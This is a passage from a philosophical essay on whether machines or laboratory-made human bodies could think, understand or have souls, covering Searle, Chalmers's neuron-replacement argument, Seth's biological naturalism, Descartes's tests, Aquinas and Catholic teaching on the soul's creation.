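Maxwell could have replied that the waving magnet does produce a kind of light, but that the magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see it. The length of a wave is its speed divided by its frequency, so at one wave a second each wave would be about 300,000 kilometres long. Waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The dark room showed only that the critic had looked at a very poor example of what he was arguing about. The Churchlands think that the Chinese room is an equally poor example, and that we can't tell from it what faster and better organised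 symbol handling would do. They also complain that Searle's conclusion depends almost entirely on his third premise, and that this premise is simply a denial of what his opponents set out to show.

Searle replies that light differs from symbols because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which further research could discover. Symbols have no physical effects as symbols, since the same program can run on silicon or on beer cans, and the program itself fixes only which step comes next. He also imagines getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while somebody looking through the window might read them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes any one of these readings correct.

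Searle's argument is a good objection to the view that a program, considered in the abstract, has thoughts, but few people need to hold that view. A running computer is a physical object whose parts affect one another, and a functionalist can say that what matters is this pattern of causes and the machine's connections to the world. Those connections could also rule out the idea that its symbols are about chess. If a robot regularly produces a certain symbol when it rains and then fetches an umbrella, the symbol is probably not about chess. Searle's argument therefore seems much weaker against a machine that runs the program and interacts with the things its symbols are about than against the program alone.

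Searle tries to extend his Chinese room argument to networks that work more like brains. He imagines a gymnasium full of people who know no Chinese, each doing the job of a node or connection in such a network. The Churchlands answer that it doesn't matter whether any of these people understands Chinese, since no neuron understands English. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10³ connections each, so they calculate that a full simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of ten thousand Earths. They would expect such a gym to think if it copied a brain faithfully, though they don't claim to know that it would.

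### Other chemistries

Even if Searle is completely right, the question of what a thinking thing can be made of remains open. He treats it as a matter for experiment, as he does with his Martians and his comparison with photosynthesis. He says that any other system capable of producing a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric engine must be as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, though it needn't burn petrol.

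An artificial mind needs only the causal powers of a brain that matter for thinking, and we don't know which those are. The Churchlands point out that a brain can smell bad when it rots, but an artificial brain wouldn't need this power, just as an aeroplane doesn't need to lay eggs to fly.

Searle is impressed by how specific the known cases are. At least some kinds of thirst, for example, depend on particular neurons in the hypothalamus, which fire because of a substance called angiotensin II. But a grandfather clock also depends on its pendulum, and a wristwatch keeps time without one, so this dependence doesn't show that thirst always requires those neurons. The Churchlands describe an artificial retina built by Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology. Its circuits follow the anatomy of a cat's retina and respond to real light. Its output is strikingly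 similar to that of the real organ, though it contains none of the brain's chemicals. The artificial retina doesn't see anything, because it has no brain to send its signals to, but it shows that one stage of seeing can happen without the usual chemistry.

The comparison with photosynthesis makes the rest of the inquiry sound easier than it is. Chemists could test a substitute for chlorophyll by measuring the sugar it helped produce, but thought has no such product to measure. We can look at what an artificial being does and how closely it resembles us inside, but people disagree about how much weight to give each.

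### One neuron at a time

Functionalists start from the idea that the same mental state could exist in differently built things, which philosophers call multiple realisability. An octopus has a very different nervous system from ours, but we don't think this alone shows that it can't be in pain. The idea doesn't imply that you could make a mind out of anything, just as you can make a mousetrap out of many materials but not out of one too soft to hold a mouse.

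To get from octopuses to silicon, functionalists often use a thought experiment that Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, traces to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The best-known version comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks to you.)

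Chalmers first says what the chips have to preserve. A system's functional organisation consists of a number of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states change. In a system of *n* parts, each part *i* has a rule *fᵢ* of the form

*next state of part i = fᵢ(present states of parts 1 to n, present inputs)*

with further rules for the outputs. Two systems have the same organisation if their parts match up and obey the same rules, even if one consists of neurons and the other of chips. Chalmers requires a description detailed enough to settle everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks that the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

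He then argues that experience depends only on this organisation:

1. Suppose that it doesn't, and that a silicon robot with your organisation has no experience.
2. There could then be a series of cases between you and the robot, each with one more chip than the last and all with the same organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series your experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules, switches off a whole world of sights and sounds. No other law of nature is known to work like that.
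5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series sees a dull pink while sincerely insisting that it's bright red. He is conscious and reasons as well as you do, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the robot probably has experience after all.

Chalmers offers this as an argument about what is likely under the actual laws of nature, not as a proof. He extends it to a system close to Searle's Chinese room. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, then letting each of them take over more of the others' work, keeping written records, until one person does everything. Chalmers thinks this system would have experiences if the causal process still worked in the same way. The person inside wouldn't have those experiences, and would only be keeping the process going.

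(A companion argument concerns what sort of experience the robot has. If chips made you see blue where neurons made you see red, surgeons could fit a switch between the two, and the apple on your desk could keep changing colour without your ever noticing.)

Block disputes step 5, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). Chalmers says nothing is wrong with the man in the middle, because he functions exactly as you do. Block replies that something is wrong with a man whose judgements about his own experience are all mistaken, and that Chalmers can't define "working properly" by organisation alone without assuming what he wants to prove.

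Mogensen himself looks for a third possibility besides sudden disappearance and fading. Suppose you replace the planks of a wooden boat with steel ones. At some point it becomes unclear whether this is still a wooden boat, but no single plank makes the difference, and the boat never changes shape. Suppose also that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same but becomes less clearly a pattern of *brain* activity. In the middle of the series, it's unclear whether the man has your vivid experience but clear that he doesn't have a duller one, so he is never definitely conscious and wrong about his experience.

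If Mogensen's assumptions are right, step 3 leaves out the possibility that there is no fact about whether someone is experiencing anything. That idea is odd, and Mogensen accepts that his assumptions are controversial, but they aren't absurd.

### Searle's patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle tells a similar story about a patient who is going blind. Doctors put silicon chips in the visual part of her brain and continue until the whole brain is silicon. Searle thinks at least three outcomes are logically possible. Her mental life might carry on as before. Her experience might instead shrink while her behaviour stays the same, so that when the doctors hold up something red, she wants to cry out that she can't see anything but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Or she might keep her whole mental life but gradually become paralysed, so that the doctors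 give her up for dead.

Searle uses the story to separate having a mind from behaving as if you had one. He also calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the powers of neurons, though he presents this as his view of the facts and not something he could prove by reasoning alone. In his 1990 article he had been less firm, saying that for all we know a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips.

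The paralysed patient is no problem for Chalmers, because her chips have failed to preserve her organisation. The patient who hears her own voice is a more direct challenge, because she isn't mistaken about her experience and knows that she is going blind. Chalmers asks where in her head this knowledge could be. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when she was thinking about something else, and the chips are doing what the lost neurons would have done. So nothing in her has changed that could correspond to her amazement.

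This seems a serious difficulty for Searle, who believes that brain processes cause mental states. He could avoid it by saying that she loses her experience without feeling any amazement, but then she is in the same position as Chalmers's man in the middle.

The patient feels herself disappearing, and Searle infers from this that the chips have failed to produce a mind. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, also objects that the chips may have produced a new mind, which now speaks through her mouth, answers to her name and really does see red. Neither the patient nor the doctors could tell.

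### Would the words keep their meaning?

Chalmers's argument is about experience, but we asked whether the synthesised people's words mean anything to them. It isn't obvious that the argument carries over to that question.

Chalmers's thought experiment, in which silicon gradually replaces a person's neurons, can be repeated with meaning in place of colour. At one end of the series, you believe that it's raining. At the other, the silicon robot supposedly believes nothing. A sudden loss of all meaning at the ten-billionth neuron is as strange as a sudden loss of experience, but a gradual loss of meaning is easier to accept than a gradual loss of experience. The man in the middle of Chalmers's series was implausible because he had confident false beliefs about what he was experiencing. If his beliefs fade too, he has fewer to be wrong about. To rule this out, Chalmers has to assume that what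 someone believes depends on how their brain functions, and many of his opponents would deny that in the case of silicon.

Some of the views discussed above would make the step easier. If supporters of phenomenal intentionality are right, a robot with your experiences has much of your intentionality too. Those who tie meaning to the past can also say that a patient's thoughts keep their meanings when her neurons are replaced, because the replacement doesn't change her past.

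A newly manufactured robot with the same organisation has no such past. Chalmers says it would have the same experiences as the patient, but on Davidson's view it would still have to come into contact with rain before it could mean anything by "rain".

### A pattern of firing is not enough

If organisation matters, it has to be more than the right neurons firing at the right times. Blackmon imagines cutting every connection between your neurons and attaching each neuron to a computer that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired anyway. The computer follows instructions set in advance and receives no input from the neurons, so none of them affects any other. The question is whether you would still be thinking.

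If the right pattern of neural firing is enough to produce your thoughts, the neurons needn't be near one another and could be scattered from Mars to Venus. Blackmon adds that we might not need a computer to make them fire in that pattern either, since some of the neurons in the world's heads probably happen to be firing that way now, and together they would be having your thoughts.

Most people will prefer to say that the neurons must affect one another. Blackmon finds this mysterious, because each neuron is in the same condition either way, and it would seem like magic for your consciousness to depend on where a signal came from. But a row of dominoes shows a similar difference with no mystery. You can tip the first domino and let each knock over the next, or you can hide a pin under every domino and trip them all at the right moments. Each domino falls the same way in both cases, but only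 the first case is a chain reaction. A functionalist can say that thinking, like a chain reaction, consists of the parts acting on one another.

### What a chip would have to do

The replacement story assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, partly because neurons do much more than pass signals along.

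Seth takes one example, nitric oxide, from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Neurons use this gas to signal, and it drifts freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along the neurons' connections, so the chips would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Another example is the electrical spike, which we usually treat as a neuron's message. Work by Chintaluri and Vogels suggests that some spikes protect the cell from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen. If so, a neuron sometimes fires partly to stay healthy, and you can't fully separate its signalling from its metabolism, the chemistry by which it uses energy and keeps itself going.

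Engineers like to separate what a device does from what it's made of, but nothing about evolution requires that separation. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving his circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. Brains evolved through a much longer process of the same sort, and may rely on many accidental features of their chemistry.

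This makes it doubtful that anybody could build Chalmers's robot out of silicon. It doesn't refute his principle, which, as Mogensen notes, is only that a silicon system would have your experiences *if* it had your organisation. Seth thinks we learn little about our own world by imagining things that its laws probably forbid. That is a fair objection if we want to know what to expect of silicon, but less fair if we want to know why silicon would fail. A chip that doesn't respond to nitric oxide hasn't copied the organisation, so a functionalist would also expect problems.

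Functionalists and biological naturalists may disagree less in practice than they seem to. The more of a neuron's activity you count as part of its role, the fewer things can play that role, and if you count enough of it, only a living cell can. They still disagree about why metabolism matters. A functionalist cares about it only as far as it affects what the system does, whereas a biological naturalist may think a mind needs it even if something else could produce all the same effects.

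### Which part of being alive?

Biological naturalists have found it hard to say which biological property a mind needs. In his post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that it often isn't clear what animals have that computers lack, or why it should matter. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner welcomes the approach but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that we can draw a convincing line.

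Metabolism shows why it is difficult to choose which features to copy. It can't be enough for thought, since yeast has it. Every thinker we know of has a metabolism, but that alone doesn't show that thought needs one, because every thinker we know of also contains carbon. Seth's examples show that metabolism is intertwined with signalling in our brains, but not yet that it has to be in every brain.

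Seth thinks that conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He mentions devices that already connect living neurons to ordinary electronics. These neurons are alive and have the right chemistry, but it would be rash to conclude from that alone that they think, since liver cells are alive too. They lack most of a brain's organisation and have no body to look after. The synthesised people have all of these features, so a biological naturalist has no more reason than a functionalist to doubt that they have minds.

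Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of human writing to produce text, share our words but very little of our structure. When a model prints "It is raining", the sentence is about rain because we can read it that way. Searle would say that it is about rain in no other sense, and that the model is his Chinese room with a bigger rule book. The case is less simple for those who tie meaning to the past, because a model, unlike Swampman, has a history that connects it with our use of the word. If English speakers had used some other word for rain, the model would print that one instead. But training rewards the model for predicting text, not for being right about the weather, so on a theory like Dretske's its inner states might have the function of indicating which word comes next. On Davidson's view, we can learn some words, such as "Plato", from reading alone, but only because we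 have encountered other things directly, and a model trained only on text hasn't encountered anything directly.

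## Whether an intelligent mind needs a special act of creation

Searle looks for what a mind needs in the brain's powers, Davidson in a person's past and Seth in the chemistry of living cells, all of which are part of nature. An older tradition holds that nothing in nature is enough. On this view, we can reason only because we have souls, which matter could not have produced and God must create directly. Chemists might then assemble a perfect human body that could not think because it had no soul.

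### Where souls come from

In the theology of the soul, "creationism" is the view that God creates a new soul for each human being. The word more often refers to the belief that God made the first humans directly instead of letting them evolve. The main Christian alternative to creationism about the soul is traducianism, the view that parents pass on a soul to their child along with a body. Tertullian was a traducianist around AD 200, while Augustine never decided between the two views.

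The origin of the first humans and the origin of each soul are separate questions. You could believe that God made Adam from dust and that every later soul came from the person's parents. Or you could believe that the human body evolved and that God still creates each soul, a combination that Pope Pius XII allowed Catholics to consider in 1950. So evidence that our bodies evolved does not refute creationism about souls.

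Traducianism seems to explain more easily why children often have their parents' temperaments. *Body, Soul and Creation*, an appendix to Gifford lectures by the theologian E. L. Mascall, answers that body and soul develop together and influence each other, so a child could inherit mental traits through her genes even if her soul was new. Mascall also argues that a soul takes up no space, so nobody could make one from pieces of other souls. A traducianist might reply that a soul could produce another without losing a piece of itself, as one candle lights another.

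Mascall denies that God interrupts nature when he creates a soul. He follows Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who thought that God creates a thing and keeps it in existence by the same act. On this view, everything depends on God as much now as when it began to exist. A soul would then be special because no natural cause could produce it, and believers in special creation have to give some reason for thinking so.

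### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes supposes that God forms a human body exactly like ours, inside and out, but at first puts no rational soul in it. Its heart beats, and it does everything else that our bodies do without thought. Descartes finds none of the functions that depend on thinking in this body until he supposes that God has also created a rational soul and joined it to the body.

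Descartes thought we could tell if the soul was missing, and he proposed two tests. The first is whether the being can use language as we do. A machine might ask what you want if you touch it in one place and cry out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another. But it could not arrange its words to "respond to the meaning of all that might be said in its presence" (Gerald Massey's translation in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*), which even the dullest human being can do. The second test is whether it can act well in many different situations. A clock keeps time better than we do but can't do anything else, and he thought that any machine, however good at some things, would fail at others and so show that it had no soul.

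His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A body that works only by the arrangement of its parts could not answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, or act well in every situation.
2. Human beings can do both.
3. So human beings have a rational soul, which does not come from matter.
4. Whatever does not come from matter, God must expressly create.
5. So God expressly creates the rational soul.

Even if the soul does not come from matter, it does not follow that the soul is expressly created, because it could come from the parents' souls, as traducianists hold.

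Descartes thought that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason can be used on every occasion. The number of possible remarks helps explain why this impressed him. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 5,000²⁰, or about 10⁷⁴, strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but even if only one in a billion made sense, a machine with a separate part for each sensible remark would need more parts than there are atoms in the Sun.

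But a machine doesn't need a separate part for each remark, because it can follow a general procedure. A pocket calculator that adds any two eight-digit numbers can correctly answer about 10¹⁶ questions without having 10¹⁶ components. Descartes had no proof that conversation was beyond every such mechanism. Benacerraf makes the same complaint in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003). Descartes himself called success by a machine only "morally impossible", meaning too unlikely to take seriously.

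### How machines now do on the tests

In 1952 the physicist Donald MacKay described a mechanism that might learn to talk. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay (1953) imagines it first striking keys at random on a typewriter with 5,000 keys, one for each word. The mechanism then adjusts the chances of each word according to the words before it, so that after "eaten my" it favours names of food. MacKay thought it could in principle correct itself if it had enough English text. Today's language models also learn from text which words are likely to come next, though in a far more complicated way.

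Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave such models a version of Turing's test in 2025. Each judge held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

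Five minutes of chat is much less than Descartes asked for. Turing did not set five minutes as a pass mark, and *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure comes from a separate prediction he made about machines in the year 2000. The judges were also trying to identify a human being, which is not quite the same as finding out whether something can answer whatever is said to it. For example, judges may recognize a model because it knows too much. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed the test in Finland but warns that it might not pass in other social worlds. Still, people now talk to language models for hours about almost anything, and the replies usually fit what they said, which Descartes would hardly have expected from an arrangement of parts.

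His test of action is harder to pass, but there is recent evidence on it too. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player must explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. With the reasoning kept, it finished 96% of levels in fewer moves than the median person who completed them. The human results came from about 500 members of the public.

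Nobody had told the model how the games worked, so its success is strong evidence against the idea that a machine needs an arrangement made in advance for each action. It is weaker evidence that a machine could cope with what Descartes called all the occurrences of life. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, so doing well at them doesn't show that a machine could nurse a sick child or calm an angry neighbour. Nor does ARC Prize claim that the model has human-level general intelligence.

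If a machine passed both tests completely, that would refute Descartes's claim about what matter can do, and his argument for special creation would fail with it. But it would not show that we have no souls, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Nor would it show that the machine could think, because Searle's room was also supposed to give perfect answers without understanding them. Someone who still trusted the tests could say that God had given the machine a soul.

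The French physician La Mettrie drew a bolder conclusion in the eighteenth century. Benacerraf explains that La Mettrie accepted Descartes's tests, believed that people could build a machine to pass them, and inferred that a human being is a machine. This doesn't follow either, since an aeroplane and a sparrow can both fly even though the sparrow has no engine.

### Aquinas on thinking without an organ

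Aquinas's argument doesn't depend on what machines fail to do. In the first part of his *Summa Theologiae* (questions 75, 90 and 118), he reasons from what human beings understand:

1. The human intellect grasps universals, such as what it is to be a triangle, and not only particular triangles.
2. No bodily organ could do this.
3. So the intellect has an activity that it carries out without a bodily organ.
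4. Something that can act without matter can exist without it, and does not arise from it.
5. What does not arise from matter can begin to exist only if God creates it.
6. So God creates each human soul.

The premise about organs comes from a comparison with the senses. When you look at a triangle, your eye takes in that triangle, with sides of a particular length. A triangle you draw to help you think also has a particular size and shape. But when you understand why the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180°, you understand something about all such triangles. Aquinas thinks a bodily organ could take in the form of a triangle only as the form of a particular triangle.

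Aquinas knew that a blow to the head can stop someone thinking. He argued that the intellect needs images, which the body supplies, much as sight needs colours. On this view, an injury takes away the images and leaves the intellect with nothing to work on, so the effects of strokes and alcohol don't refute him.

Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, objected in 1998 that Aquinas commits a "content fallacy" by inferring what a thought is like in itself from what it is about. The printed word "triangle" is a particular patch of ink, but it applies to every triangle. If a patch of ink can be general in this way, perhaps a state of the brain can be too.

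Aquinas's defenders can answer that the ink has only derived intentionality, so its generality comes from the people who read it. This is a fair reply, but the question then becomes whether a brain state could have original intentionality. We have already discussed several theories of how it might, and the fact that triangles are universal gives no separate reason to reject them.

### Ross on addition

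The American philosopher James Ross defended the premise about organs in a different way in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992). He used a puzzle from Kripke about an invented operation called "quus":

*x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57*

*x quus y = 5, otherwise*

If a calculator has never received a number as large as 57, everything it has done so far fits both plus and quus. We could test it on 57, but another invented operation would differ from addition only for larger numbers, and we can't test them all. Looking at its wiring doesn't settle the question either, because a real calculator runs out of digits and eventually breaks, so we have to decide which of its responses would count as mistakes. Ross concludes that nothing physical about the calculator makes it a device for adding rather than for one of these other operations.

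Ross thinks human beings are different because we really do add. When you add 2 and 3, you are doing addition itself, not something that has merely resembled it so far. He says the same about following a valid form of argument, so anyone who concluded that people never do such definite things would have to deny having reasoned validly to that conclusion. He infers that this kind of thinking can't be wholly a physical process, since no physical process is definite enough.

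In 1990 Millikan published an answer to Kripke's puzzle that also applies to Ross's argument. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. Everything male hoverflies have done fits this rule, but it also fits a peculiar rule that makes an exception for some speed at which no female has ever passed. Males have this mechanism because their ancestors caught females by following the ordinary rule, and the exception had nothing to do with their success. Millikan thinks this history makes the ordinary rule the one the mechanism is supposed to follow.

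Ross might object that the past catches fit both rules equally well, but only the ordinary rule explains why the catches happened. Millikan's answer therefore seems good for hoverflies. It works less clearly for arithmetic, since our ancestors' survival didn't depend on adding forty-digit numbers. Perhaps selection gave us a general ability to learn rules, and this ability gives each new rule its function. Ross has shown that a materialist needs to explain this, but not that no explanation is possible.

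Angus Menuge (2025) gives a related argument about insight in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*. He considers the rule that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true. He accepts that a language model can discover this rule, but says it would stop following it if engineers retrained it on enough bad reasoning, whereas a logic student who has understood why the rule works would keep it even after months of exposure to fallacies. But retraining a model changes its inner connections directly, as brain surgery might change the student's. If a surgeon could make her accept fallacies, that would not show that she had never understood logic.

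Menuge also argues that the rules of logic don't exist in space and time, so a physical system can't interact with them. But if they have no effects, it is just as hard to see how they could act on an immaterial soul.

Even if the intellect works without an organ, Aquinas also needs the claim that matter couldn't produce it to conclude that it requires a special act of creation. He thinks a power in matter can't have an immaterial effect. But if nature has laws like those Chalmers proposes, linking brains with non-physical experience, a soul could be immaterial and still arise whenever somebody built the right sort of brain. Aquinas would consider this impossible, but the argument from universals doesn't show that it is.

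### Thinking matter

John Locke, writing in the late seventeenth century, doubted that we know enough about matter to say what it can't do. *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), an essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky, quotes at length a passage in which Locke could see no contradiction in God giving "certain systems of created senseless matter" some power of thought. Locke found it hardly more difficult to understand how God could add thinking to matter than how God could add a second, thinking substance.

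Newton's work on gravity had made Locke's suggestion easier to believe. The planets moved as Newton had calculated, even though people had supposed that one body could move another only by touching it, and Newton himself called action at a distance a great absurdity. Chomsky concludes that our failure to imagine how something could happen is evidence about our own minds and very little evidence about nature. In the eighteenth century Joseph Priestley developed Locke's suggestion further.

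Locke's suggestion that God could have given matter the power to think weakens the case for special creation, though Locke didn't claim that matter actually thinks. If God gave matter this power through a general law, like the one we imagined connecting brains with experience, a new mind would need no individual act of God beyond whatever keeps everything else in existence.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that matter could not naturally have the power to think. In the *Monadology* (1714), he imagines a thinking machine enlarged until we could walk into it as we would a mill. Inside we would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that would explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to something without parts.

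The mill doesn't show that the parts couldn't produce a perception. You could walk around inside a giant chess computer and see only switches, even while it was threatening your queen. To recognise the threat, you would need to know how the switches were working together. Leibniz could reply that the threat is no longer puzzling once somebody explains the program, but nobody can yet explain experience in that way, as we saw with Searle's comparison to liquid water.

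Mascall gives a more exact version of the same argument. We can solve an equation only for the variables in it. The equations of physics have variables for quantities such as mass and electric charge, but none for surprise or pain. He concludes that no physical description of an organism or a machine can imply that it is conscious.

But temperature doesn't appear in the laws of motion for single molecules either. In a simple gas, we connect the two levels by

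*average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT*

where *m* is the mass of a molecule, *v* is its speed, *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature. Given this connection, the motions of the molecules settle the temperature. So the absence of a word for pain from physics doesn't prove that the physical facts leave pain open. Mascall can still point out that we have no such formula for pain, which brings back the disagreement over zombies.

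Mascall concludes that if physics can't settle whether a machine or an organism is conscious, it can't show that one isn't. He thinks God decides whether it is. Believers may think that God always gives consciousness to sufficiently complex bodies, or that he rarely does. Mascall says they will have to investigate, unless God has revealed the answer.

### Turing and MacKay

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing considered the theological objection that no machine can think, because thinking belongs to the immortal soul and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted none of this, but he tried to answer it in its own terms. He said the objection seriously limited God's power, since God could surely give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, presumably along with a better brain.

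He then argued that people who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have a child. Both, he wrote, would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

His reply shows that a maker need not compete with God, but not that God would give the machine a soul. Believers have a reason to expect an ordinary baby to have a soul, since they think that God gives souls to human beings generally. They have no similar reason to expect one in an elephant or a computer. The synthesised people fall somewhere in between, because they have human bodies, as a baby does, but no human parents.

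MacKay, a Christian, raised the question of bodies more directly. Discussing the personality of an artefact in his 1953 paper, he asked whether God's permission to bring up new personalities restricts how people may make the necessary bodies, or from what materials. He found no specifically Christian objection to an artificial person, whether made of protoplasm or copper, and recommended "reverent agnosticism". He thought it would harm the faith to rule out something God seemed to have left open.

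MacKay also thought that people made the idea sound sillier than it was. A mass of radio valves can't fall in love, but neither can the nerve cells that a surgeon sees on an operating table, because it is the person who falls in love. So we should compare an artefact's personality with a human personality, and its valves with the nerve cells.

MacKay claimed that an artefact could in principle meet any test of mind that we could specify, because specifying a behavioural test exactly amounts to specifying a mechanism that could pass it. This claim is too strong, because we can say exactly what would count as predicting next week's lottery numbers without knowing how to build a machine that does it. But MacKay did not rely on tests to show that an artefact would have a mind. He thought that observing behaviour cannot prove even that other people are conscious.

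The mathematician H. Martyn Cundy, commenting on the paper, answered with an argument from C. S. Lewis. If the motions of atoms wholly determine my thoughts, I have no reason to think that they are true, so reason can't be the product of a mechanism. MacKay replied that a sum on a blackboard is made of chalk, but we don't check it by studying the chalk. We can describe the same calculation in terms of physics or of logic, and neither description excludes the other. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the physical events follow the logic so often. In a computer they do because engineers designed it that way, and a materialist would say that natural selection and learning had a similar effect on us.

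MacKay distinguished having a mind from having what he called spiritual life, which he thought no one has automatically and God gives to people who repent. The anatomist J. T. Aitken made a similar distinction in the discussion. He could believe that an artefact might learn to make moral judgements of a sort, but not that it could glorify God unless God gave it a spirit. So a Christian might think that something more, such as spiritual life, needs a special act of creation even if an ordinary mind does not.

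### What the Catholic Church teaches

The Catholic Church, unlike MacKay, has a definite teaching about where souls come from. Its *Catechism* says that "every spiritual soul is created immediately by God", that the parents do not produce it, and that it is immortal. "Immediately" here means that God creates the soul without using any created thing as an intermediate cause.

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence and human intelligence. It describes human intelligence as the activity of a whole person, body and soul, who can seek the truth and love other people. According to the note, AI can perform sophisticated tasks but can't think, and we should regard it as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. The note warns against judging intelligence only by what a system can do, so on this view a machine that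 passed Descartes's tests would still not be thinking. Pope Leo XIV made a similar point that June in a message to a conference in Rome, writing that access to data, however extensive, is not the same as intelligence.

These two texts are about computing systems. They don't tell us what to think of a living human body that began in a laboratory, and the teaching in the *Catechism* doesn't settle the matter by itself. Someone might argue as follows:

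1. Only God can create a human soul.
2. So the people who made the assembled woman did not create one.
3. So she has no soul.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because God might have created a soul for her himself. According to the *Catechism*, parents can't create souls either, so if the argument were valid, it would show that no child has a soul. The argument would also need the premise that God never gives a soul to a body that people have made. The arguments of Descartes and Aquinas don't support this claim about what God chooses to do. They are meant to show that every human thinker depends on God for a soul, however the thinker's body was made.

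Nor can we infer it from the belief that people ought not to make such a body. The Catholic Church condemns in vitro fertilisation, but *Donum Vitae*, the 1987 Vatican instruction that explains why, also tells Catholics to accept every child born this way as a gift from God.

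## What theories of the soul predict about people made in a laboratory

If God might give the assembled woman a soul, he might also withhold one, and her makers would want to know how they could tell. Suppose they finish the body, warm it and start its heart. Four things could happen:

1. The body doesn't live. Its heart soon stops, although nobody can find anything wrong with it.
2. It lives as an animal without reason. It eats, sleeps and pulls its hand away from a flame, but it never holds a conversation or works anything out.
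3. It behaves like a person but understands nothing. It remarks that it is raining and means nothing by it.
4. It is a person.

We can call these outcomes the corpse, the animal, the mimic and the person. Materialists expect a person, although those who think that thought depends on a being's past may expect a mimic for the first few days. A corpse or an animal would astonish them if the copy was good. Believers in souls disagree about what to expect, and some can't give a firm answer because they believe the decision is God's.

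### The vine and the hammock

Aristotle's followers hold a view called hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form. On this view, a living thing is matter organised by a form, and its soul is that form, not a separate thing inside the body. In *Immediate Animation and Delayed Hominization*, the Jesuit philosopher Donceel compares the soul to the shape of a statue or the meaning of a sentence. Oak trees and beetles therefore have souls too, though only human souls are rational.

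A statue has a shape but no soul, so hylomorphists need to distinguish two sorts of form. A substantial form makes a thing the kind of thing it fundamentally is, while an accidental form only rearranges or modifies things that already exist. Feser (2023) gives the example of a hammock made from liana vines. A living vine has a substantial form because it grows as a result of what it is. The hammock has only an accidental form, since it can hold a sleeper only because somebody tied the vines together for that purpose.

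If the assembled woman is like the hammock, she is a lot of chemicals in a human arrangement and has no soul of any kind. Aquinas gives a reason to doubt this in his *Summa Theologiae*. *Whether a sale is rendered unlawful through a fault in the thing* considers gold made by alchemists. Selling it as gold is fraud if it lacks the nature of gold. Aquinas thought people could tell the difference, because he believed real gold makes people joyful and helps with certain illnesses. But if alchemists ever did make real gold, they could lawfully sell it as gold, since human art can use natural causes to produce natural and true effects.

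In *On Alchemy*, a short passage about the water used in baptism, Aquinas explains how this could work. Art can't give anything a substantial form by its own power, but it can bring the right agent to the right material, as when someone puts fire to something flammable and the fire burns it. Aquinas believed that some animals arose from rotting matter in a similar way, and he wrote that art could produce frogs and snakes.

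His remarks suggest an argument about the synthesised body:

1. If a thing's natural powers are really its own, it has a substantial form, even if people set the natural causes to work.
2. The synthesised body breathes, digests and heals by its own powers.
3. So it has a substantial form and isn't a mere artefact.
4. The substantial form of a living thing is its soul.
5. So the synthesised body has a soul of some kind.

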